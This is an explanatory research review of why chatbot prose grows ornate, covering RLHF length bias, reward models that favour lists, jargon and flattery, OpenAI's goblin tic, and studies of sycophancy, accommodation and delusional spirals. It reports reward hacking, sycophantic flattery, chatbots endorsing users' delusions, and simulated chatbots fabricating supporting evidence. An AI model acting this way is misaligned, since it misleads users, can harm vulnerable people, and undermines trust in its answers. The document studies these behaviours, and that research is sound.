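The formula also suggests that, at each reply in a conversation, a trained preference could add a constant to the log-odds that the starting model would give an ornate reply after reading the transcript. If the starting model's log-odds are $g$ times those of the previous reply, this is the loop equation $x_{t+1} = b + g\,x_t$, where $b$ is the difference in reward divided by $\lambda$. With $b = 0.2$ and $g = 0.9$, the chance of an ornate reply rises from 55% in the first reply to 79% in the tenth and levels off at 88%.

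With the much larger $b$ of 5.7 from the table's last row, the first reply is already ornate 99.7% of the time, so that rate can hardly rise as the conversation continues. On this simplified account, which nobody appears to have tested, style can drift much only when the trained habit is weak, because a strong habit already shows in the first reply.

### Length

The 55.7% figure comes from *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in RLHF by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). They trained versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama on three sets of preference data: answers to general questions, compared by people (WebGPT); technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack); and dialogues in which a model wrote both the better and the worse reply (RLCD).

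| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from sorting replies into groups of similar length and measuring how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so the policy had improved its score almost entirely by writing more. The Stack replies were already close to the length limit before training, so there was less to gain from making them longer.

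The training data favours longer replies only weakly (55.7% of the time), but the reward model's scores correlate strongly with length (0.72). To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence about each pair during training. Its confidence stayed low for most pairs. Where it was high, the model usually favoured the longer reply, including in most of the pairs it got wrong. Length dominated because it is easier to learn than quality. Removing the length imbalance from the data didn't reliably help. On WebGPT it eliminated the correlation, but the reward model then picked the preferred reply only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

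In another test, they replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close each answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the WebGPT answers trained this way to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. These answers averaged 118 tokens. When the researchers instead drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the average was 141 tokens, but the judges preferred those answers only 48% of the time. So training for length had changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the starting model prevents padding by repetition, so the model learns to be more descriptive. If so, rewarding length would directly make prose more ornate, but they didn't count adjectives or figures of speech. The judges were OpenAI models standing in for people, and may have had a length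 bias of their own.

Longer answers can be better. The models are also old, and developers now sometimes use length penalties in training to counter length bias. The study is still the clearest demonstration of how a small imbalance in the data leads to a model that writes more than twice as much.

### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Reward models overvalue other features too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite replies to strengthen one feature at a time, then compared people's judgements of the plain and altered versions with reward models' scores. The human judgement was the majority vote of three people on each of 100 pairs per feature.

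One plain ten-word reply is that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The lengthened version is 41 words long and describes stronger muscles as "muscular fortification through resistance training". The sycophantic version of another reply includes "It's truly amazing how perfectly exercise aligns with optimal health outcomes". These examples show that the features are hard to isolate, since the lengthened version is also more pompous and the sycophantic one is full of intensifiers.

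The four reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version higher in 60.1%. People also liked the lists, so the scores conflicted with their choices in only about 15% of those pairs. The scores conflicted with people's choices in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, and in 39.4% of pairs across all five features. On average, the presence of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

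The reward models chose flattering replies about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. Chatbots acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human judges with a chatbot to save money may therefore add a bias toward flattery that the human judges didn't have.

Part of the bias was already in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when only one reply had one, and the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time. But jargon comes with other qualities in ordinary data. Someone who uses a technical term may also know the answer, so a reward model can learn to value the term itself. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the reply with the unwanted feature lost, the reward model's disagreement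 with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but by only 3 for length. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery.

The study tested reward models and judges but didn't train an assistant on their scores, so it doesn't show how much of each bias a chatbot would pick up. It also covers only single questions and answers. This matters for drift because someone judging one reply may like the opening "What a great question!" but can't tell whether the previous nine replies opened the same way.

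### How model prose differs from human prose

None of those five features is ornament as such. The evidence on ornament comes from comparing finished models with human writers.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took 12,000 texts from six genres, including news, fiction, academic papers and television scripts. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author wrote next. The model and human passages were therefore roughly the same in genre and length. All six models produced usable output for about 8,300 of the texts.

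GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did, as in its sentence about a wrestler who, "leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows". It used nominalizations, which are nouns such as "development" made from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often. It used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and 23% of its texts contained "tapestry". Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words stand out in a news report but not in a novel, and they suspect a taste for "grandiose, if hollow, summative sentences".

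They also compared versions of Llama 3 with and without instruction tuning. The base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates, but the tuned models didn't. The words that the base models most overused included "bananas" and "Deborah", the latter largely because one text repeated the name 308 times. The tuned models overused "palpable", "unease" and "camaraderie". Both versions had learned from the same kind of internet text, so this is good evidence that the overuse of such words comes from post-training. It is unclear which part of post-training is responsible, because the companies don't publish the details.

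Smaller findings are consistent with this. In an experiment with volunteers, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found about 33% more adjectives, 14% more nouns and half as many pronouns in model-written essays as in human ones. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted "one of the most", the usual start of a hedged superlative, 2,787 times in its collection of model text and 870 times in its collection of human text. These are raw counts, so the ratio depends on the sizes of the two collections.

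Emotional tone varies between models. According to *llm style*, an annotated reading list kept by the statistician Alex Reinhart, a 2026 study by Mansfield and colleagues found more language of approval and admiration in GPT-4o's writing than in people's, but flattened emotion in GPT-5's. OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. The list also covers a study by Hamilton and Mimno in which four models wrote 20,000 stories. Nearly 90% contained stock elements, such as a character called Elias or Elara, a lighthouse, or a clockmaker. These elements are rare in the training data of OLMo, the one model whose data are public, so a model can favour elements that were uncommon in its training.

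Newer models have a somewhat different problem. Their prose is figurative and hard to read, but compressed rather than padded. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, with human writing. All nine used more rare word combinations and more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that normally need a living subject, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". In chat, most also strung more nouns together.

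The human baseline for chat was film subtitles, which are an imperfect match. Clark and colleagues therefore also translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. The odd features became rarer after translation, though some of the drop occurred because machine translation makes any text more ordinary. The drop was small or absent for older Llama models and the base version of OLMo. It was larger for the instruction-tuned version of OLMo, and larger still for the version trained to reason.

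They suggest that the pressure comes from training on mathematics and code, where software checks the answer and the writing doesn't have to be pleasant to read. To test this, they penalised a small model for length, and it learned to drop optional words such as "that", even in constructions it hadn't been trained on. On this view, human feedback pushes towards longer replies and automatic checking towards denser ones, so a model trained with both could become more ornate over a conversation without its replies getting longer. These habits can change between versions, as Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

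The gap between the models' wording and the translated version was generally smaller in essays written from a single prompt than in chat and coding sessions of up to 12 exchanges. Clark and colleagues speculate that some of these patterns emerge over long exchanges, which would be drift. But essays differ from chats in many other ways, so comparing early and late replies would test this better.

### OpenAI's goblins

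Outsiders can seldom trace a particular mannerism to a particular reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using the creatures in metaphors. The level didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI took no drastic action.

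The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found that the mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT then offered. This personality, "Nerdy", was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is nearly 80 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

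The playful instructions explain part of that. To find the rest, OpenAI used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare replies from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with replies to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores on average to replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The company had meant only to reward playfulness, and creature metaphors evidently counted as playful.

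Goblins also appeared in replies to users who had never selected Nerdy. OpenAI tracked mentions during training both with and without the Nerdy instructions, and they rose together by nearly the same proportion. Reinforcement learning had applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread to replies without them.

Training on the model's own replies could then spread the tic further. In OpenAI's account, some of the playful replies that earn a high reward contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then use some of the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them produces the tic even more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

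OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4's replies dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words. The instruction doesn't change the trained model, and users can remove it.

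This account comes from OpenAI itself, which reports relative increases but not how many replies mentioned goblins to begin with. OpenAI also doesn't report training the same model with and without the reward, which would be the most direct proof. Still, the concentration in one personality, the higher scores and the parallel rise without the Nerdy instructions support the explanation.

In both the goblin loop and a long chat, a model's output becomes part of its later input. But the goblin loop runs across rounds of training and changes the model's parameters, which a conversation does not. A habit of mentioning goblins that comes from training can therefore appear in the first reply of any user's new chat, while one that the model picked up from its own earlier replies disappears when the user starts a new chat. The two loops can combine, because a tic that training has reinforced is more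 likely to appear early in a conversation, where the model can then copy it.

### Does the style come from alignment training at all?

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) had 13 models write 1,000 texts each and counted 24 features, such as headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". The paper divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large collection of human text, so a ratio of 1 means that a model uses the feature as often as people do. On average over the models, the ratio was 169 for headings, 37 for "delve into" and 0.03 for semicolons.

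Four of the models came in a base version and an instruction-tuned one. The table gives the average ratio over all features.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training neither causes the reshaping nor makes it worse, but the results don't support that conclusion. A $p$-value of 0.26 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time, so the test can't rule out chance, but it doesn't show that the two versions are alike either. The average more than doubled after tuning in three of the four pairs, and a more sensitive test might well have found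 an effect.

One rare feature can also dominate the averages. If they cover all 24 features, headings account for about 84% of the tuned OLMo's score. The human collection used for OLMo contains almost no headings in this format. They are about 800 times as common in the other collection, which would give OLMo a ratio of 2.6 for headings instead of 2,097. Without headings, the tuned OLMo would still score more than twice as high as the base version. In the Llama 3.1 pair, the only one where the score fell, "delve into" makes up about 60% of the base model's average. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so its base version may have learned the phrase from chatbot prose already on the internet. The Mistral models aren't a true pair, because the base model is version 0.3 and the tuned one is version 0.2.

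Another difficulty is that base models don't answer requests reliably. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) notes that they tend to be unstable when asked a question directly, so it first shows them three worked examples, with the formatting in one version and without it in another. Mahapatra used 15 essay prompts, such as one on analysing the causes of climate change. A base model might continue such a prompt with a list of further exam questions, which would count as heavy formatting. Reinhart and colleagues gave base models ordinary prose to continue, which is the task these models are built for.

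The first part of the paper's two-part explanation is "context shift". Models learn from every kind of document, but people mostly ask them for explanations, which contain more headings and stock transitions than the average text. This is plausible, and it would raise the ratios however the model was trained, since human essays on remote work would also contain "in conclusion" more often than random web pages do. But it can't explain why GPT-4o used "tapestry" in so many genres, because that comparison held genre constant.

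The second part is that some features strongly constrain what follows. Once a model has written a heading and two bullet points, more headings and bullet points become very likely, whereas a semicolon has little effect on the next sentence. This self-reinforcement happens within a single text, but in a chat the same process could carry formatting from one reply to the next. Mahapatra acknowledges that no experiment has verified either part as a cause.

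The proposed remedy is to reward small models for spreading their probabilities more evenly while they first learn to predict text. At the recommended setting, the average ratio is 0.78, which is closer to human writing than any commercial model by the paper's measure. But an average near 1 can hide large errors in both directions, and this model used "robust" 4.6 times too often and never used an ellipsis. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts human text, also rose from 48 to 787, so it is hardly a good example of natural style.

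The two accounts conflict less than the paper's conclusion suggests, because they mostly measure different things. Mahapatra counts formatting and stock phrases, and the effect of tuning on these does seem to vary. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten topics and found 28 formatting features in the base version's output but only 5 in the tuned version's. Em dashes fell from 0.49 per 1,000 words to none, while text from an OpenAI model had 14 per 1,000. Reinhart and colleagues measured grammar and vocabulary, and found that tuning moved the Llama models away from human writing. So tuning can remove one mannerism while adding another, depending on what each developer rewards.

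Context shift and post-training may also be hard to separate in principle, because teaching a model to treat nearly every message as a request for a helpful explanation is itself a shift of context. Testing the same model after each training stage would show how much each stage contributes. This can be done with OLMo 3 and another open model, Tülu 3, because their developers have published a copy from each stage.

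## How agreeing with users and imitating them raises the tone

A model's first reply already shows a trained preference for emphasis. From the second reply on, the model is also responding to a person who has read its earlier prose and may have liked it. Two habits could let that person influence the model's later replies. One is sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise. The other is accommodation, in which the model adjusts its wording and tone towards the user's, as people do with each other.

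In the invented exchange about the garden shed, the writer never reacted to the praise. If they had answered the first reply with "Thank you, I'm so glad you liked it!", a sycophantic model would probably have praised the next version more, and one that imitates users would have copied the exclamation mark. The writer's next message might then have been even warmer.

A model can agree with users without imitating them, and vice versa. For example, it can tell users in flat prose that they are right about everything, or reject an idea in the user's own slang.

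### When imitation escalates

Pure imitation brings two partners together without raising the tone. Suppose the model writes at $a$ times the emphasis of the user's message, plus a fixed extra amount $b$, and the user answers at $c$ times the emphasis of the model's reply. If $m_t$ is the emphasis of the model's reply number $t$, then

$$m_{t+1} = b + a\,c\,m_t$$

This is the loop equation with a carry-over of $g = ac$. If each side matches the other exactly, the emphasis stays where it started. If the model overshoots by 10% ($a = 1.1$) and the user matches it, the emphasis grows 2.6-fold over ten exchanges. With the same overshoot, if the user answers at only 80% of the model's emphasis ($c = 0.8$), $g$ is 0.88 and 28% of the original emphasis is left after ten exchanges.

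Adding a fixed amount $b$ also raises the tone, which levels off at $b/(1-ac)$ if $ac$ is below 1. So accommodation can explain growing exaggeration only if models exceed their partner's tone in one of these two ways.

### Matching grammar and wording

In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) tested whether models pick up a partner's sentence structures. In separate experiments with GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, they created 17 agents, gave each a different way of speaking, and had every pair discuss what makes a good day.

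Software broke each sentence into grammatical rules. "We gave the policeman a toy", for example, uses a rule that puts two noun phrases after the verb. For each rule a speaker used in the second half of a conversation, the researchers checked whether the partner had used it in the first half. They made the same check against a random speaker from another conversation. If speakers adapt to each other, the check should succeed more often for the partner than for the random speaker.

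GPT-4o adapted about as much as people do, and Llama adapted more. For a rule of average frequency, being in the same conversation raised the log-odds of a match by 0.198 for GPT-4o, which makes the odds about 22% higher. The same analysis of human telephone calls gave 0.228, or 26%. For Llama, the paper gives 0.505 in its results table but 0.364 in its text, so the odds were either 66% or 44% higher.

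Kandra and colleagues ran 520 further conversations between one pair of agents to see how this develops, comparing the two speakers' grammar in successive stretches of 200 words. The difference shrank throughout, and fastest at the beginning. Some of this convergence may not be adaptation, because both agents were the same model and could have become more alike by reverting to a shared default. The first test controls for this, since a shared default would also have raised the matches with other conversations.

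Neither test shows which way the style moved. Two speakers can become more alike by both getting plainer or by both getting more ornate.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and a set of everyday dialogues. They had a model take over one speaker from the sixth turn, while the other speaker's words still came from the original conversation. This let them compare each of the model's turns with what the human speaker had said at that point. They tested 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, half of them without instruction tuning.

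The features were length, the use of common function words, repeated names and the share of new words. For length and function words, they scored how close a reply was to the partner's last turn as

$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the values for the two turns. A perfect match scores 1. A reply three times as long as the partner's turn scores 0.5, and so does one a third as long.

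The models' turns were significantly closer to their partner's than a random line of dialogue was in 81% of the 48 combinations of model and dataset for length, and in 85% for word choice. They were also closer than the human speaker's turns had been in 63% of combinations for length and 79% for word choice. Blevins and colleagues call this "over-converging", meaning that the model's turn resembled the partner's more than a human's did. The term doesn't mean that the model went past the partner to something longer or stronger. The score can't detect that, because it treats a reply that is too long like one that is too short.

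Instruction-tuned models repeated names more than the untuned ones but generally adapted less, because their own habits interfered. For example, the largest tuned Gemma used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47% of turns. Most of the models' first contributions were also closer to the earlier turns of the speaker they had replaced than to the partner's. Human speakers show the same pattern, and it fits the evidence that a model draws heavily on its own side of the transcript.

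The experiment provides little evidence about wordiness, because Blevins and colleagues cut off the models' turns at 40 tokens. They also put the models into dialogues between people, where a chatbot's usual manner would be out of place.

### Matching a partner's feelings

Emotion is more closely related to exaggeration than grammar is. For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues collected over 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used software to score each turn from 0 to 1 for each of eight emotions.

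The chatbots' emotion scores rose with those of the user's preceding message, but by much less. The slope was steepest for joy, at 0.33, so when a user's joy score went up by 0.3, the reply's went up by about 0.1. The slope was shallowest for surprise, at 0.07. In the loop equation, a slope of 0.33 limits the carry-over to 0.33, even if the user matches the chatbot completely. The resting point is then at most about 1.5 times the fixed extra amount, so the scores level off.

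Chu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the chatbots amplify emotion. When a user's score for an emotion first went above 0.5, the chatbot's next reply scored higher than the chatbots' average for that emotion. This shows that the chatbots respond to the user's emotion, but a reply can be more emotional than usual and still be calmer than the message it answers. Testing for amplification would require comparing the reply's score with the user's.

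Their data contain some evidence of a fixed extra amount. On average, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism, and less anger and disgust, than the users they were talking to.

These scores measure a classifier's confidence that an emotion is present, which is only a rough guide to how strong the emotion is. Errors in the scores would make the slopes look shallower than they are. People also tend to post their strangest conversations, and the typical screenshot showed only five turns.

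Other studies of emotion had similar results. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) found that models' replies to Twitter posts followed the mood of the post but were more positive. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025), replies to posts about climate change were mostly more neutral and less intense than the posts, although anger and fear often increased. *Don't Get Too Excited* (2025) gave two agents opposite moods, such as very excited and unpleasant for one and very excited and pleasant for the other, and let them talk for 20 rounds. Their emotions were more evenly balanced than when the models wrote without a partner, though one model, Mistral, changed little.

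That last result doesn't show what two enthusiastic partners would do, because partners with opposite moods can meet in the middle just by matching each other. Still, the studies together suggest that models follow a partner's tone only part of the way and add some cheerfulness of their own. That could make a conversation with a plain-spoken user warmer over the first few replies, but it wouldn't make it steadily more extravagant.

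### Two weeks of conversation as context

Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State (2025) used real conversations to test whether a long history with a user makes a model more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, they had 38 students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept each student's questions in one continuous conversation. These conversations averaged 90 questions and about 34,000 tokens.

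The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" The forum's readers had judged that the person asking was in the wrong. GPT-4o judged a reply sycophantic if it didn't hint at any wrongdoing. Each model answered with no history, with a participant's full history, and with a short profile of the participant that software had generated from that history.

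| Model | Sycophantic replies, no history | Change with full history | Change with stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

A short profile affected three of the models much more than the long conversation it came from. The models received the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the history. If so, a user could still get a flattering answer in a new chat, because the profile carries over.

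Llama is the exception, showing a large rise when given the full history. It also produced nonsense with 38% of the histories, and the researchers had to leave those cases out.

Llama became 15 points more agreeable and Gemini 9 points, even when the context consisted of unrelated conversations that ChatGPT had generated. Those conversations contained nothing about the participant, so the models can't have been adapting to a person. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The models may also have been copying the obliging assistant whose replies filled the context.

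Jain and colleagues also tested whether models mirror a user's views, which is different from telling users they did nothing wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained a possible policy on each of ten political topics, and participants rated how close each explanation was to their own politics. Giving the models a participant's conversation history made no overall difference to the ratings, but when a model could work out the participant's politics, the ratings rose by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

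This is good evidence that context can make a model more agreeable, and that the effect varies a lot in size between models. It's only indirect evidence about tone. The judge looked for missing criticism, not for praise or superlatives, so it would count a dry "you did nothing wrong" as sycophantic. The researchers limited replies to 75 words, so the study couldn't show whether they grow longer. They also compared a full history with none, which doesn't show whether agreement grew gradually.

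### Giving way to an unhappy user

Tests that follow sycophancy from turn to turn mostly don't measure tone. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations. In the debate part, the model has to defend an assigned position while the user sends the same message four times, beginning "I do not agree with your argument". In the other two parts, the user justifies a stereotype or insists on a false belief. The main score is the average turn at which the model first abandons the right position, so a higher score is better, up to about 5.

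GPT-4o scored 4.67 in the debates, 2.92 on false beliefs and 1.23 on stereotypes, so the same model can give way more readily in one setting than in another.

Hong and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning. When Llama 3.1 8B took its assigned side of a debate in its first reply, it still held that side in its second reply 94% of the time before tuning and 45% after. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 71% to 15%. The largest models showed no such drop. The rate went from 100% to 99% for Llama's 70-billion-parameter version and from 89% to 100% for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter version.

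None of this measures flattery. *FIGS* (2026), a later test of sycophancy, points out that the user in these debates never makes a claim of their own, so the model has nothing to praise. It also notes that SYCON-Bench evaluates each reply separately and would miss a model that gradually accommodates the user without changing sides. *SPINE* (2026) extends the pressure to 25 turns and adapts each challenge to the model's last reply, but it also studies a user who objects.

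Deference can also lower the tone if the user objects to exaggeration. A model that gives way when someone disagrees should also give way when someone writes "stop gushing". Sycophancy makes prose more exaggerated only if the user welcomes exaggeration, or at least doesn't resist it.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Many users apparently welcome flattery and agreement, at least in the short term. Hong and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become overly flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said at the time that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

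The flattery came with a change between releases and didn't need a long conversation to appear. But OpenAI's explanation also involves a feedback loop with users, in which people approve of warm replies, training makes such replies more common, and more people receive them. The first step can also happen within a single conversation, when a user writes "I love this" and that approval becomes part of the model's input for its next reply.

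### Ideas that grew together

The most extreme cases of users and models encouraging each other are what researchers call delusional spirals, in which a person becomes convinced of something outlandish over a long series of chats. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the conversations in which the model was identified were with GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Flash labelled each message for 28 kinds of behaviour, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

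In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that a shift the user had described was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Moore and colleagues noticed that the chatbots commonly restated what the user had said, extended it, and then declared the result unique or important. When one user recalled the idea that an AI's inability to feel stillness might bar it from sentience, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

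Here the model does go further than the user, who offered a tentative thought that the model described as a contribution to two fields. The accommodation studies couldn't have detected this kind of overshooting because they measured grammar and emotional tone, not the size of claims.

Users sometimes raise the tone first. Moore and colleagues estimate that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot made claims of grand significance. Flattery may keep people talking, which would give any drift more time to develop, or users who are already absorbed may draw more flattery from the chatbot.

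Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but their definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener also does. The participants' conversations had gone badly wrong, so none of these rates applies to ordinary chats. The rates were also calculated over whole logs, so they don't show whether the claims got grander as a conversation went on.

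### Who keeps the spiral going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from a similar group of users, also 19 people, to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. Chatbots endorsed one in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs.

The researchers then estimated how much each such message raised the log-odds that later messages would also endorse a delusion. Each of the four routes of influence they modeled has an immediate strength and a half-life, the number of turns the affected party takes before half of the influence is gone. The last column gives the average influence, in log-odds, that had built up at any point in the logs.

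| Route of influence | Immediate strength | Half-life in turns | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is strong but brief. After two turns, about 5% of it remains, compared with 58% of the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect, a log-odds increase of 1.09, which nearly triples the odds.

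Mehta and colleagues treat influence between user and chatbot, in either direction, as sycophancy. They conclude that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more than sycophancy to sustain the delusions. This agrees with the experiments in which replies attributed to a model influenced it more than the user's arguments did. In these logs, a user could raise the level with one message, and the influence of the chatbot's own replies would then keep it high.

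The estimates come from the order of messages, not from an experiment. A conversation about a supposed discovery will probably stay on that topic, so a message that endorses the discovery will predict another endorsement even if it doesn't cause it. Simhi and colleagues found that this kind of similarity between messages accounted for much of the persistence they measured in refusals. The labels also record only whether a message endorsed a delusion, not how grand its language was.

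### How mere agreement can inflate a belief

A claim can grow even if the chatbot never goes beyond what the user says. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule.

The user starts out giving each of two opposing claims a 50% chance of being true, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In every round she states an opinion, choosing each claim with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, making up evidence if necessary. The user then updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

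Each report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. To become 99% sure of the false claim, she needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes 12 more reports for the claim than against it. A sycophantic chatbot makes that imbalance likely, because once she leans one way, she states that opinion more often and gets more support for it.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, she became that sure half the time. Even sycophancy in one round out of ten raised the rate significantly. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence or warning the user lowered the rate, but neither removed the effect.

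In this simulation, every report has the same strength and only the user's confidence grows. Agreement can escalate without the overshooting that accommodation needs, because the user takes each "yes" as new evidence. A real user who became more confident would probably write more emphatically, and a model that followed the user's tone even partly would then become more emphatic too. This link from confidence to tone is a conjecture, since the simulation contains no prose.

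Chandra and colleagues cite the case of Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The New York Times reconstructed the case from chat transcripts in 2025. Brooks eventually suspected that the chatbot was being sycophantic, but the spiral continued. Jain and colleagues mention what appears to be the same conversation and say it lasted 300 hours. Neither paper measures how the chatbot's tone changed during it.

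### Terse and critical users

If agreement and imitation were the main causes of stylistic drift, curt or critical users should get plainer prose, because the model would imitate their short messages and drop whatever they objected to.

The evidence mostly goes against the idea that imitating users raises the tone. In the conversations that Chu and colleagues collected, the users' most distinctive words included "ok", "bro" and "wtf", while the chatbots' included "smile", "love" and "smirk", though both discussed much the same topics. Companion apps' characters are designed to be affectionate, so the chatbots' words largely reflect their baseline style, but the users' bluntness evidently didn't remove it.

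Answers also get longer without encouragement. They did so with Laban and Hayashi's simulated user, who offered no praise, and in Tacheny's chain of rewrites, which had no user. GPT-4o reportedly went back to flowery prose even after a user told it to be objective, whereas a model that was only deferring to the user would have kept its prose plain.

Flattery can still lengthen a reply indirectly, because restating a user's idea, extending it and explaining why it matters all take words. In Moore and colleagues' logs, the chatbots summarised the user's message in 36% of their own messages. Nobody appears to have counted how many words this adds.

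No one seems to have tested a model by asking it the same series of questions in a plain, an effusive and an irritable tone and counting the intensifiers and metaphors in its tenth reply. If sycophancy or accommodation drives the drift, the effusive user should get the most ornate prose and the irritable one the plainest. If all three get similar prose, the cause lies in the model's training or in its own earlier replies.

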